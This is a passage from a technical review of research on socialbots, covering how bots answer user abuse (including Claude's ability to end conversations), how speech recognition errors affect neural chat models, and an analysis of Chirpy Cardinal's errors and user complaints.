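| Avoid, with name | 39% | 94% | 1.0 |
| Avoid, with new topic | 58% | 47% | 7.3 |
| Avoid, with name and new topic | 35% | 41% | 8.6 |
| Ask why | 52% | 95% | 1.1 |
| Ask why, with name | 64% | 95% | 1.3 |
| Object, with new topic | 57% | 47% | 6.8 |
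| Empathise, with new topic | 46% | 43% | 6.7 |

In both tests, users were least likely to re-offend when the bot avoided addressing the abuse, used their name and offered a new topic. The effects of the name and the new topic differed between the tests. In the first, adding the name to an avoiding answer reduced repeats, but a new topic by itself made no clear difference. In the second, a new topic roughly halved the re-offence rate, and the name helped only when the bot also offered a new topic.

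The second result deserves more weight because that test had between 836 and 1,859 conversations for each answer, while the first, judging by its margins of error, had only about 50 to 140. Paranjape and colleagues proposed that hearing their own name after "Why did you say that?" led users to defend themselves, but with so few conversations, the rise from 52% to 64% could easily be chance. Adding the name to that question made no difference in the larger test.

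The rise in the rate for plain avoidance, from 55% to 92%, is harder to explain. The second test used a different list of offensive phrases, and it would have counted more repeats if that list was longer. But a longer list should have raised the rate for every answer, and the rates for most answers with a new topic fell. Li and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

In the second test, users who offended again after a bare "I'd rather not talk about that" nearly always did so on their next turn, and the few who did not offend again left almost at once. A bare refusal gives a user nothing to talk about, so the obvious choices are to repeat the remark or to leave. When the bot offered a new topic, the users who did not re-offend stayed for another 12 to 16 turns on average.

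Asking users why they had made an abusive remark worked slightly less well than avoidance alone. Li and colleagues had hoped that the question would make users reflect, but it prompted them to repeat the abuse. When the bot also changed the subject, the rate of repeated abuse was 3.5 percentage points lower with empathy than with avoidance. The researchers concede that this difference could be a false positive, because they made several comparisons without correcting for them.

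The benefit of using the user's name is also uncertain, because the bot could only use the names of people who had given one, and they may have been friendlier to begin with. The comparison between answers with and without a new topic does not have this problem.

### Approval and effect

Onlookers in the crowd evaluation scored polite refusals highest, but in the second Stanford test, users were offensive again 92% of the time when the bot politely replied "I'd rather not talk about that" and said nothing else. Changing the subject reduced repeat offences the most, but the onlookers ranked it only sixth of 12 types of reply.

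These results don't conflict, because the two measures capture different things. An onlooker judges the bot's reply against a standard of conduct. A re-offence rate measures what the user does next, which depends partly on whether the bot has given them something else to say. It also treats a mild swear word and a violent threat alike. A user who leaves in disgust counts as a success, so it matters that Li and colleagues also measured how long users stayed.

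A low re-offence rate does not show that an answer was right. Dinan and colleagues object that some answers that reduce repeat offences may still appear to condone what the user said. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results. More than half of the offensive turns were sexual and Alexa has a female voice by default, so a bot that pleasantly changes the subject to music may teach users that such remarks go unnoticed. On this view, an answer that fails to stop the user may still be better if it makes clear that the remark was unacceptable.

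It is unknown how much harm a bot does outside the conversation by avoiding a user's abuse rather than confronting it. Cercas Curry and Rieser argued in 2018 that developers should discourage abuse because people may come to treat other people the way they treat machines. Their evidence was indirect, including research on violent video games, and neither Stanford test followed users after they stopped talking to the bot.

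The second Stanford test suggests that a bot can object to an offensive remark and still reduce repeat offences. When the bot objected and then changed the subject, 47.1% of users offended again, compared with 46.6% when it avoided the matter and changed the subject, which is no real difference. Among users who did not offend again, those who heard an objection stayed for 12.3 more turns on average, compared with 13.5 for those whose remark the bot avoided. However, the objection was mild ("I don't think we should be talking about that"), and the result may not hold for a sterner one. The team did not test some other approaches, such as jokes, because of concern for customer satisfaction under the Alexa Prize rules.

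An objection also does more harm than a change of subject when the bot is mistaken. Li and colleagues made their trigger cautious, but in a hand-checked sample about one in 12 of the turns it caught were not overtly offensive. Checking transcripts also can't reveal cases where the recogniser turned an innocent sentence into an offensive one. A user who had said nothing wrong might find a sudden question about musicians odd, but would have good reason to resent a reprimand.

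For a socialbot of this kind, the best-supported answer is therefore a short, mild objection, optionally with the user's name if known, followed at once by a new topic. A developer who trusts the trigger less can have the bot change the subject without objecting.

### Ending the conversation

A bot can also refuse to continue the conversation, as Microsoft's Zo did. The Next Web's *Alexa needs to shut down sexual harassment by shutting down* (2018) argued that Alexa should deny its services to people who harass it. Developers can't use a re-offence rate to judge whether this works, because a user can't offend again once the conversation has ended.

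In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its large language models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as a measure for extreme cases in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations*, the company's examples include requests for sexual content involving minors. This threshold is far higher than in the Stanford tests, where a single offensive phrase triggered a scripted answer.

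The stated purpose also differs. Cercas Curry and Rieser wrote in 2018 that the well-being of conversational systems was not in question, and they wanted to discourage abuse for the sake of people. Anthropic developed its feature mainly as part of exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI models. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, now or in the future, but it considers letting Claude leave potentially distressing conversations an easy precaution in case it does. It also mentions that the feature is relevant to alignment and safeguards.

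AiNews' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* reports that Claude does not end a conversation if there are signs of self-harm or urgent danger. A person in crisis may be abusive and still need help. When Claude does end a conversation, the user can no longer write in that thread but can start a new one or continue from an earlier message. This spares the model the rest of the exchange, but to find out whether it also makes people less abusive, Anthropic would have to compare how the same users behave in their later conversations.

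## 2020: what speech recognition errors do to a model trained on typed text

Speech recognition errors can make a neural generator respond badly even when the user is polite. Developers had trained and tested large neural chatbots such as Google's Meena on typed text, and it was unclear how well such models would work with speech transcripts. As far as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon knew, their 2020 study was the first to measure this on a leading open-ended chatbot.

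The Amazon researchers chose TransferTransfo, the Hugging Face entry that had led the automatic scores at ConvAI2. Hugging Face had built it on GPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. The researchers trained it further on Topical-Chat, the crowdworkers' typed conversations, teaching it at the same time to write a reply and to pick, from five candidates, the reply that a crowdworker had typed next. Random guessing on the second task would score 20%.

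In the tests, the model received only the user's last turn. A deployed bot also has its own previous question to go on, which can help it make sense of a garbled answer, so the tests were harsher than real use in this respect. (Researchers have since put spoken input to much larger models.)

### How to simulate a speech recogniser

Recording thousands of conversations is expensive, so the researchers first damaged the typed text with a program that imitates recognition errors. Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, describe how such a program works:

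1. It takes a collection of real transcripts, each paired with the words that the person actually said, and lines up the two versions.
2. It counts how often the recogniser turned each word or short phrase into each other one. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
3. Given a new sentence, it splits the sentence into words and short phrases, and replaces each at random in proportion to the counts.

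Suppose speakers said "ton" 100 times, and the recogniser transcribed it as "ton" 80 times, "tongue" 15 times and "done" five times. The simulator will keep "ton" 80% of the time and replace it with "tongue" 15% of the time. If a word is missing from the table, the simulator finds the listed word with the most similar spelling and may use one of that word's errors.

A developer may also want more errors than the original recogniser made. Wang, Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, adjust the error rate of each word by the rule

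(1 − new rate for the word) / (1 − old rate for the word) = (1 − new overall WER) / (1 − old overall WER)

Raising the overall WER from 20% to 30%, for example, makes the right-hand side 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A word that the recogniser got wrong 40% of the time is now wrong 47.5% of the time, and one that it got wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 17% of the time, so words that were harder to recognise are still harder.

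Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built their confusion matrix from an internal Amazon user study and made copies of Topical-Chat at four error rates. Amazon released the data publicly, and Hakkani-Tür's *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge* lists a version of Topical-Chat with simulated errors among the resources for the university teams.

### How much the errors hurt

The table shows how often each model picked the true reply in conversations about subjects that were common in the training data. The middle column is for the model trained on typed text, and the last column is for models trained on text with the same kind of damage as the test text.

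| User's turn in the test | Trained on typed text | Trained on matching damage |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | 73.7% | – |
| Without punctuation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Simulated errors, WER 10% | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| Simulated errors, WER 15% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Simulated errors, WER 20% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Simulated errors, WER 30% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

Removing the punctuation lowered the typed-text model's score by four points, even though every word was still correct. The drop was 4.5 points when the user's turn had several sentences and 2.2 when it had one, presumably because punctuation shows where sentences end. The paper does not say whether the simulated transcripts lacked punctuation too. If they did, getting ten words in a hundred wrong lowered the score by only about three points more than removing punctuation alone.

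Speech recognition errors seemed to harm the writing task less. Perplexity on this task rose from 18.4 on typed text to 20.5 at a WER of 30%. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average probability that the model gives to each word of the true reply, so a perplexity of 18 corresponds to a choice among 18 equally likely words. This measure is not very sensitive to misunderstandings, because the model predicts each word after seeing the earlier words of the true reply, and those words often determine the next one whatever the user said.

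Real errors did about as much harm as simulated ones. The researchers tested the model on the conversations that people had read aloud, 40 about common subjects and 40 about rare ones. On common subjects, the model picked the true reply 76.3% of the time when given the typed originals and 65.6% when given the transcripts. On rare subjects, its score fell from 78.6% to 69.4%.

In one of these conversations, a crowdworker had typed "I heard that is cost like $110 million" and called it "a ton of money". The transcript read "by her Ladic is coast like, hungry and 10 medium", followed by "a tongue off money". The model trained on typed text replied, "that is crazy, i wonder if she can eat the food?" The "she" probably came from "her", and the food from "hungry", which had been "hundred". A model trained on simulated errors replied, "yeah, it is. that is a lot of money." It had apparently relied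 on the one important word that the recogniser got right. (It then added that the American people need that much money, so it was still not much of a conversationalist.)

### Training on simulated errors

This example overstates how well the remedy worked. Training on simulated errors did help when the test errors came from the same simulator, as the table shows. At a WER of 30%, it recovered 4.2 of the 13.7 points lost to the errors.

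Training on simulated errors recovered very little accuracy on the recordings. On the common subjects, the best of the four models trained this way picked the true reply 67.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the model trained on typed text and 76.3% without any errors. Forty conversations of about 20 turns give roughly 800 test questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. Comparing models on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, but a gain of 1.6 points could still be chance. On the rare subjects, the best model was trained on correct words without punctuation. It scored 71.3%, compared with 69.4% for the model trained on typed text and at most 71.2% for those trained on simulated errors. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from training the model to handle missing punctuation.

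Human judges also found little difference between the models. They read the typed conversation and rated replies that four models had written from the error-ridden transcript, on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 5. On the common subjects, the model trained on typed text scored 3.2 ± 0.25, the model trained without punctuation scored 3.4 ± 0.26, and two models trained on simulated errors scored 3.2 ± 0.24 and 3.1 ± 0.25. On the rare subjects, the typed-text model scored 3.6 ± 0.25 and the other three all scored 3.7 ± 0.23. The intervals overlap within each set of subjects. The judges did not rate any replies to clean text, so we can't tell from these scores how much the errors had harmed the replies.

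The results were probably weak because the simulated errors didn't match the real ones. Only about 10% of the substitutions in the real transcripts occurred anywhere in the simulated data, which also had more inserted and deleted words. A confusion matrix can only reproduce errors like those in the data used to build it, and that data came from a different group of speakers talking about other things.

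Simulated errors can be much more realistic when the simulator learns from conversations like the ones it will imitate. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues built a simulator from conversations with an Alexa program that talks about films, and tested it on other conversations with the same program. A classifier trained to tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried a more elaborate method, in which a synthetic voice read the text over recorded background noise and a real recogniser transcribed the result. This took more computing and matched the real errors less closely. Most of its errors were missing words, while the most common real errors were substitutions. Background noise is only one cause of errors, and a synthetic voice lacks the accents that cause others.

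Wang and colleagues show how much the match matters. Their model sorted what people said to a restaurant-information system by purpose, such as asking for a kind of food. After training on correct text, it was 97.0% accurate on correct text and 80.8% accurate on transcripts with a WER of 28%. Their results on the transcripts were:

- 81.1% after adding simulated errors based on recordings from other kinds of system
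- 82.9% after adding simulated errors based on the restaurant system's own transcripts
- 83.0% after adding the real transcripts themselves

A well-matched simulator was therefore almost as good as real data, but to build one, a developer must already have transcripts from the system it simulates. Simulated errors helped weaker models more. A much smaller network gained 3.9 points from the poorly matched errors, and a model trained on only 1% of the data gained 21.

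Even the real transcripts left a gap of 14 points. Wang and colleagues found that over 90% of the mistakes were common to all four models they compared. In about 54% of these shared mistakes, the transcript contained none of the person's words, as when "Danish" became "the address". In another 32%, the recogniser had changed the meaning, for example from "no Italian food" to "would like Italian food". A human reader would get these wrong too. More training on text can't help here, because a model trained to treat "would like Italian food" as an error would fail the people who do want it.

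### What reading aloud leaves out

The recordings contained real recognition errors, but the volunteers were reading out sentences that other people had typed, so they had no need to hesitate, start again or trail off. The sentences were also long. Users of Gunrock, the socialbot from the University of California, Davis, that won the 2018 competition, spoke an average of seven words at a time, little more than a third of the length of a turn in Topical-Chat. *Gunrock* (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the bot was designed to draw out longer answers, so a typical user of another bot may well have said less. When a turn is very short, a model has less context to draw on if one word is misrecognised.

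For a later Amazon study, *How Robust r u?* (2021), Kim, Liu and colleagues recorded 107 unscripted spoken conversations. In each, one person played a tourist in San Francisco and another looked up hotels, restaurants and sights for them. The tourists said "ummm" and "uhhh" and changed course mid-sentence, and the recogniser turned one request for an expensive price range into "the expensive pressure engine". The researchers then tested a program that tracks what a customer wants, such as the area and price of a hotel. Its developers had trained it on typed conversations about Cambridge, England.

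The program scored 90.8% on typed conversations for the details it filled in, and 43.2% on spoken ones. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of details it found with the share of its answers that were right.) When the researchers gave it perfect transcripts of the spoken conversations, typed by people, it still scored only 48.6%, so recognition errors explain about five of the 48 points it lost. The way people speak and the change of city, which brought in many new names, probably each explain a good part of the rest, but the study can't separate the two. Recognition errors accounted for more of the loss in a second task, detecting questions that called for a fact from a hotel's or restaurant's information pages.

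These systems were task-oriented, and a socialbot may not need to catch every detail. Still, the result suggests that the read-aloud test understates how badly a model trained on typed text handles speech.

### Restoring punctuation

Other repairs either made the transcript more like the text the model was trained on or added information that the transcript lacked. Restoring punctuation mainly does the former. The Gunrock team removed the punctuation from a collection of film dialogue and trained a network to put the sentence breaks back. *Gunrock 2.0* (Liang, Chau and colleagues, 2020) reports an F1 score of 84.4% for this network, which did worse on long turns. The team raised the score to 91.9% by using different networks, more hand-labelled examples and longer context.

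Such a network supplies information about where people usually divide their sentences, but not about where this user paused. The recogniser has that information, but according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), Amazon gave the teams no word timings or pauses in 2017. By 2019, Gunrock received the timing of each word and used it to filter out false corrections.

Paranjape and colleagues noticed that Chirpy Cardinal's neural generators were much more likely to answer a user's question if it ended in a question mark. Using conversations with their own bot and with Gunrock, they trained a classifier that recognised questions from the words alone with an F1 score of 92%. They then added a question mark whenever the classifier detected a question. This simple fix addresses a problem that comes entirely from the difference between typed and spoken text, since people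 who type a question usually end it with a question mark.

### Matching names by sound

A language model trained on typed text has little information about which names sound alike. Phonetic correction adds this information by comparing the recogniser's output with a list of names that the user might plausibly have said, and can turn "and rice" into "Anne Rice". When a Gunrock user recommended a film whose title the recogniser transcribed as "stars born", the bot searched a list of popular films by sound and found *A Star Is Born*. Khatri and colleagues describe how the 2018 version of the bot made such comparisons only for words in which the recogniser had little confidence.

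Chirpy Cardinal searched all of Wikipedia, so it needed a way to choose among many similar names. It converted each phrase in the transcript into a sequence of speech sounds and looked for article names with a similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 is identical. "Four v ferrari" has ten sounds and *Ford v Ferrari* has the same ten plus a "d", which makes the similarity 2 × 10 / (10 + 11), or 0.95. The bot then ranked the candidate articles by

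score = monthly views of the article × links that use this name for it × similarity in sound

The first two factors represent how likely anyone is to bring up the subject, and only the third depends on what the recogniser produced. This works well when a user wants to discuss a famous film, but the bot will choose a famous film over an obscure one with a similar name. Paranjape and colleagues found that the component that identified names was one of the hardest parts of the bot to build. Hakkani-Tür's *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Year IV* reports that, for the next competition, Amazon gave every team a name recogniser it had trained to withstand recognition errors.

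### Using several transcripts

Most systems use only the recogniser's first choice of transcript, but its other choices contain information about the sound that is missing from the first. *Improving Spoken Language Understanding By Exploiting ASR N-best Hypotheses* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone said "track on bose". The recogniser's first choice was "check on bowls", its second was "check on bose", and its third was correct.

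These researchers tried to sort 8.7 million requests to a voice assistant into 23 subject areas, such as music or shopping. Their best network converted each of the recogniser's top five transcripts of a request into a list of numbers and averaged the lists. It made 14% fewer mistakes than a network that used only the first transcript, and 25% fewer on requests the recogniser got wrong. Perfect transcripts would have reduced mistakes by 27% overall, so using the alternatives made up for about half of the harm from recognition errors.

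The network had to learn from such lists of five transcripts during training. A network trained on correct text made only 4% fewer mistakes when the researchers always gave it the most accurate of the five, which no real system could reliably pick.

In *N-Best ASR Transformer*, Ganesan, Bamdev and colleagues (2021) used a simpler method: they joined the alternative transcripts into one text, with a separator between them, and gave it to BERT, a widely used language model from Google. This matched the best earlier result on a set of restaurant requests, and clearly beat it when there was little training data. A socialbot team could do the same with the alternatives Amazon supplied.

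Using several transcripts is less useful when they are all wrong in the same way. In the San Francisco recordings, the first transcripts had a WER of 24.1%, and always picking the best of ten would have lowered it only to 21.9%. Kim and colleagues found that using several transcripts made no significant difference to how well their program tracked what customers wanted. They did detect questions better when they counted a turn as a question if any of its transcripts looked like one.

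### Warped language models

Another approach was to add the noise to a language model's basic training. BERT is trained to recover the original words in a text after some are hidden and others are swapped for random words. These changes keep the number of words the same, but a speech recogniser also drops and adds words. In *Warped Language Models for Noise Robust Language Understanding*, Namazifar, Tur and Hakkani-Tür (2020) therefore added two operations to create what they called a warped language model. One inserts a random word, which the model must learn to label as inserted. The other deletes a word, which the model must supply when it reaches the word after the gap.

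They compared the warped model with a BERT model of the same size on spoken questions about flights, counting a question as correct only if the model identified its purpose and every detail. After further training on correct text, the warped model got 59.6% of the recogniser's transcripts right and BERT got 58.3%. Further training on the recogniser's transcripts instead raised the scores to 70.1% and 67.9%. Random insertions and deletions helped a little, and examples of the recogniser's actual errors helped far more, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for simulated errors.

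*Correcting Automated and Manual Speech Transcription Errors using Warped Language Models* (Namazifar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that corrects the transcript before anything else uses it. The original warped language model could not do this, because when it proposed a different word at some position, it was unclear whether the word there was wrong or the one before it was missing. The researchers added a second output that gives the type of error at each position. They trained the model on Wikipedia, and then on real transcripts paired with careful human ones, so that it could learn the recogniser's typical errors as well as the usual patterns of English.

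On a large test set, this lowered the word error rate from 15.1% to 14.3%. Also giving the model up to four alternative transcripts lowered it to 14.2%. Always choosing the best transcript from the recogniser's list would have given 11.2%, so most of the information in the alternatives went unused.

The recogniser's alternative transcripts helped more when the researchers used the model to correct transcripts typed by people. Without them, the model made the human transcripts very slightly worse, with a word error rate (WER) of about 12.4% before and after. With them, the WER fell to 11.1%. People mostly write down sentences that make sense even when they mishear, so the model needs evidence about the sound, as well as knowledge of English, to find the errors.

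The study measured only word errors, so it doesn't show whether the correction would have improved a socialbot's replies. The correction also helped least where recognition was worst. It removed 12% of the errors in turns where the recogniser's confidence was fairly high, between 0.6 and 0.8, but only 2% in turns where confidence was below 0.2 and more than a third of the words were wrong.

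## 2020 to 2021: errors and complaints in one deployed neural chatbot

Laboratory tests can measure how much a misheard sentence harms a neural generator's reply, but not how many of a public bot's mistakes start with one. Estimating that requires reading conversations with real users and classifying the mistakes. See and Manning (2021) did this in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* for one component of Chirpy Cardinal, the Stanford socialbot that Alexa customers talked to between December 2019 and June 2020.

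### How the neural module worked

The component, Neural Chat, handled everyday talk about plans, food, family and feelings. After an opening question, GPT-2-medium, a neural language model from OpenAI, wrote its lines. *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue* (See, 2021) gives the model's size as 345 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger versions existed but were too slow and expensive for the live bot. The team trained the model further on EmpatheticDialogues, the crowdworkers' conversations about emotional experiences, with the model always in the role of the sympathetic listener.

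A discussion went as follows:

1. The bot asked a hand-written question that most people could answer, such as "What did you do today?"
2. The user answered, and the model wrote 20 candidate replies to the discussion so far.
3. A program dropped candidates that reused a three-word sequence from earlier in the discussion. Of the rest, it kept those that contained a question and chose the longest.
4. If fewer than a third of the candidates contained a question, the program took this as a sign that the model had nothing good left to ask. It then chose a reply without a question and handed over to another component.

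These discussions averaged 2.75 bot turns. The team wanted longer ones, but after a few turns the model usually said something that made no sense, and the conversation rarely recovered.

The model did worst after short answers such as "okay", "nothing" or "i don't know". Paranjape and colleagues thought this was because the crowdworkers in EmpatheticDialogues write much longer and fuller messages. They chose opening questions that encouraged users to give answers more like the training data, instead of changing the model. Asking only "How are you feeling?" drew the shortest answers. Users said more if the bot first remarked that it, or other people, had been feeling down.

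### Sorting the errors

See and Manning collected 393,841 exchanges from the live bot, each containing the conversation so far, the generator's reply and the user's response. They used these exchanges to study the generator's errors and, later, to train a separate model that predicted complaints, but did not train the generator on them.

They picked 100 exchanges at random as a control sample. Amazon's privacy rules allowed only members of the team to read the conversations, so one of them did the marking, without seeing the user's next turn. The annotator looked for seven kinds of error:

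- **Repetition:** the bot says or asks the same thing again.
- **Redundant question:** the bot asks for something the user has already told it. After "i played with my sister", it asks whether the user has a sister.
- **Unclear reply:** it is hard to find any sensible meaning, as when the bot asks "What is it?" about nothing in particular.
- **Hallucination:** the bot responds to something nobody said. A user who was asked about lunch gets as far as "well i", and the bot asks what kind of sandwich.
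- **Ignoring the user:** the user asks for music to be played, and the bot says that it loves music and asks about live concerts.
- **Logical error:** the reply is on the subject but makes a strange assumption. A user plans to visit their grandmother, and the bot is sorry to hear it.
- **Insult:** a user says they are sad, and the bot supposes that they have no friends.

One reply could contain several errors. The annotator also marked two problems on the user's side. In 22 of the 100 exchanges, the main point of the user's latest turn was unclear, and in 12 the user had expressed dissatisfaction earlier in the discussion. Sixty-nine exchanges had neither problem, so three must have had both.

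Recognition errors explained only some of the unclear turns. "Maybe go to cost coat" was probably one such error (the user may have meant Costco). But some users hesitated and lost the rest of their sentence, and others answered "What do you like to do to relax?" with "yes", a reply the recogniser may have transcribed correctly.

### How many errors unclear input explains

The bot made at least one error in 53 of the 100 exchanges. It made errors in 32 of the 69 exchanges (46.4%) where the user was clear and had not complained, and in 21 of the other 31 (68%).

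The difference between 68% and 46% is large, but the higher error rate applies to fewer than a third of the exchanges. At the lower rate, the bot would have made errors in about 14 of those 31 exchanges (0.464 × 31) instead of 21. Removing both user problems would therefore have prevented only about seven of the 53 errors. Some of those seven probably stem from the earlier complaints, so unclear speech may account for even fewer.

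See and Manning call unclear user turns a major source of errors. That is fair if one counts every error that followed an unclear turn. But many of those errors would probably have happened anyway, because the bot made errors almost half the time even when the user was clear.

Unclear turns and earlier complaints changed the kind of error the chatbot made more than the number of errors. The last column below is the whole sample minus the clear exchanges.

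| Error | 69 exchanges with neither user problem | Other 31 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 3 (4%) | 3 (10%) |
| Redundant question | 11 (16%) | 1 (3%) |
| Unclear reply | 5 (7%) | 7 (23%) |
| Hallucination | 7 (10%) | 10 (32%) |
| Ignoring the user | 10 (14%) | 10 (32%) |
| Logical error | 12 (17%) | 3 (10%) |
| Insult | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Any error | 32 (46%) | 21 (68%) |

When the model could not interpret a user's turn, it often asked a vague question or replied as if the user had said something more common. Unclear user turns significantly predicted both hallucinations and unclear replies. Earlier complaints predicted that the bot would ignore the user, because the generator had no good way to respond to requests such as "stop".

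Redundant questions and logical errors were more common after clear user turns. This is partly by definition, because a bot can't ask for information the user has already given if the user has said nothing intelligible. But even a perfect transcript would not have prevented all of these errors, since the model responded with condolences to a transcript that included the words "visiting grandma."

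The estimate of seven errors is rough, with a margin of error that runs from almost none to about 13, because the samples were only 31 and 69. The annotations after unclear turns are also much less reliable than the others. It is hard to judge whether a bot has properly acknowledged a remark that makes no sense. A second annotator marked 122 exchanges, and the researchers measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement on whether the bot had made any error was 0.68 where both annotators thought the user's turn was clear, but only 0.08 where at least one thought it unclear.

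The comparison also does not show cause and effect. A user may mumble or give up halfway through a sentence because the bot's previous line was baffling.

### Clear turns can still differ from the training data

The gap between training and deployment may explain more than seven of the 53 errors, because the annotator judged whether a person could understand the user, not whether the turn resembled anything in EmpatheticDialogues. "Nothing", for example, is a clear answer to "What did you do today?", but the model handled such answers badly.

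The 69 clear exchanges may also include recognition errors like "gravel" for "travel" that the annotator could not have spotted from the transcripts.

Chirpy Cardinal used a classifier to label what a user was doing in each turn, such as answering, giving an opinion or complaining. Paranjape and colleagues trained it on conversations with Gunrock, the socialbot from UC Davis. Although these examples already came from Alexa users talking to a socialbot, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.78 on other Gunrock conversations to 0.53 on 602 turns from Chirpy Cardinal conversations. The researchers suspected that differences between the two bots' own lines caused the drop, since the meaning of an answer depends on the question.

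The researchers first tried to adapt the classifier without new human labels. They had it label Chirpy Cardinal's conversations, then trained it on its most confident labels. With 62,150 of these examples, the score rose only to 0.54, because the labels mostly repeated what the classifier could already predict. Adding 2,407 examples labelled by people corrected its mistakes and raised the score to 0.81.

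The 53% error rate is for a small model from 2019. See and Manning expected that a much larger model would have made very different errors.

### What users complained about

See and Manning defined eight ways in which a user might express dissatisfaction, and estimated how often each occurred with an automatic detector.

| Type | Example | Share of user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Asking to stop | "end the conversation please" | 3.68% |
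| Asking for clarification | "what do you mean" | 2.28% |
| Offensive remark | "stick it up your ass" | 1.54% |
| Asking to change the subject | "i don't want to talk about this" | 0.59% |
| Criticism | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% |
| Saying the bot misheard | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% |
| Privacy objection | "none of your business" | 0.11% |
| Saying the bot repeated itself | "you already said that" | 0.03% |
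| Any of these | | 11.56% |

These figures are estimates. The eight types add up to 9.03%, although their sum should be at least as large as the figure for any dissatisfaction. The researchers tuned a separate detector for the combined category, and it evidently flagged more turns. Asking to stop is also an ambiguous sign of dissatisfaction, since every user has to end the conversation eventually.

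The 1.54% figure for offensive remarks is a share of turns, so it is compatible with the team's estimate that more than 10% of conversations contained offensive language. If each turn independently had a 1.54% chance of being offensive, about 10% of seven-turn conversations would contain an offensive turn. The 1.54% figure also covers only turns that followed one of the neural module's lines.

Users let most of the bot's errors pass. In the control sample, only eight of the 53 errors (15%) drew an immediate complaint, so counting complaints alone would have missed most errors. That rate was not much higher than the 11.56% of all turns that the detector flagged. Some users explained everyday things to the bot. One answered a question about cleaning a room with "you pick things up and put them away".

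### Which errors provoked people

To find out which errors led to which complaints, See and Manning gathered another 100 exchanges for each of the eight types, making 900 in all. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each problem multiplies the odds of a complaint when the other problems are held constant. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

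Users were least tolerant of repetition, which significantly predicted six of the eight types of dissatisfaction. When the bot repeated itself, users' odds of making an offensive remark were about five times as high, and their odds of asking to stop were almost four times as high. Unclear replies led users to ask for clarification or a new subject, and hallucinations led them to say that the bot had misheard. Logical errors did not significantly raise the odds of any type of dissatisfaction, perhaps because the bot stayed on the subject.

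The researchers ran 72 such tests, and 18 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so most of these links are probably real, but the weaker ones may not be.

In 28% of the cases where users complained that the bot had repeated itself, the annotator found no error. The repetition may have happened earlier in the conversation, or the user may have heard the same line from another university's bot.

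Privacy objections were mostly unrelated to the bot's errors. Some users talked candidly about their feelings, while others answered "What are you up to today?" with "are you spying on me". Users objected most often to questions about emotions and living conditions during the pandemic. They also objected more often to questions about weekend plans than to questions about hobbies, and were happier to discuss pets and children than partners and parents. The speakers in EmpatheticDialogues had agreed beforehand to describe an emotional experience, so a bot trained on that corpus could hardly learn when personal questions are unwelcome.

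### Complaints that nobody answers

Chirpy Cardinal had patterns for common complaints, and when a user's turn matched one, another component took over to apologise, change the subject or stop. In the 12 exchanges where the user was already dissatisfied, these patterns had missed the complaint, and the neural generator continued without acknowledging it.

Dissatisfaction tended to escalate. Users who had complained had about five times the odds of criticising the bot next, four times the odds of asking to stop, and between three and four times the odds of saying something offensive. If the bot made another error, they were also more likely to raise privacy objections. Even when its next reply was good, they were still more likely to say something offensive.

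Ignoring a complaint may therefore turn a polite user hostile. But a user who set out to abuse the bot would produce the same pattern, since the early insults would count as dissatisfaction and the later ones as escalation. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to choose at random which missed complaints to answer, much as it did when it compared scripted answers to abuse.

### How the detector worked

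Chirpy Cardinal apologized when a user's words matched one of its regular expressions, which cover set phrases such as "change the subject" and small variations on them. These matches were seldom wrong, but the patterns missed complaints in unusual words. See and Manning therefore added a second method for the study, which compared each turn with examples.

One team member labelled 3,240 user turns for every type of dissatisfaction. A version of DialoGPT trained on Chirpy Cardinal's conversations then converted each turn into a list of numbers, so that turns with similar meanings tended to have similar lists. For a user turn u and a type of dissatisfaction D, the detector's score was:

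- the human label, 0 or 1, if u was among the 3,240 turns
- 1, if u matched a regular expression for D
- m / k otherwise, where m is how many of the k most similar labelled turns had the label D

The best value of k for detecting requests for clarification was 10. The turn "i have no clue what that meant" would score 0.7 if seven of the ten labelled turns most similar to it were requests for clarification. The researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as dissatisfaction when they estimated the rates in the table.

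The team tested the detector on each labelled turn, using the other labelled turns to score it. They measured precision (the share of flagged turns that are complaints), averaged over every level of recall (the share of complaints that the detector flags). A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about the share of complaints in the data. The detector scored 0.83 for requests to stop, 0.79 for any dissatisfaction and 0.47 for claims that the bot had misheard. The team had deliberately chosen a sample with many complaints, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong in ordinary conversation.

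### Predicting a complaint before it happens

A detector can identify dissatisfaction only after the user has expressed it, when it is too late for the bot to choose a different reply. See and Manning also trained a predictor that used the conversation so far and a proposed reply to estimate the probability that the user's next turn would express dissatisfaction. They trained it on 315,072 of the live exchanges, using the detector's scores as targets so that nobody had to label the exchanges by hand.

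The predictor's estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the detector's scores on held-out exchanges. Their correlation with human labels on the control sample was almost the same, 0.28, so the detector's mistakes were probably not the main obstacle to prediction. Users are hard to predict, and two people may respond to the same silly question in opposite ways.

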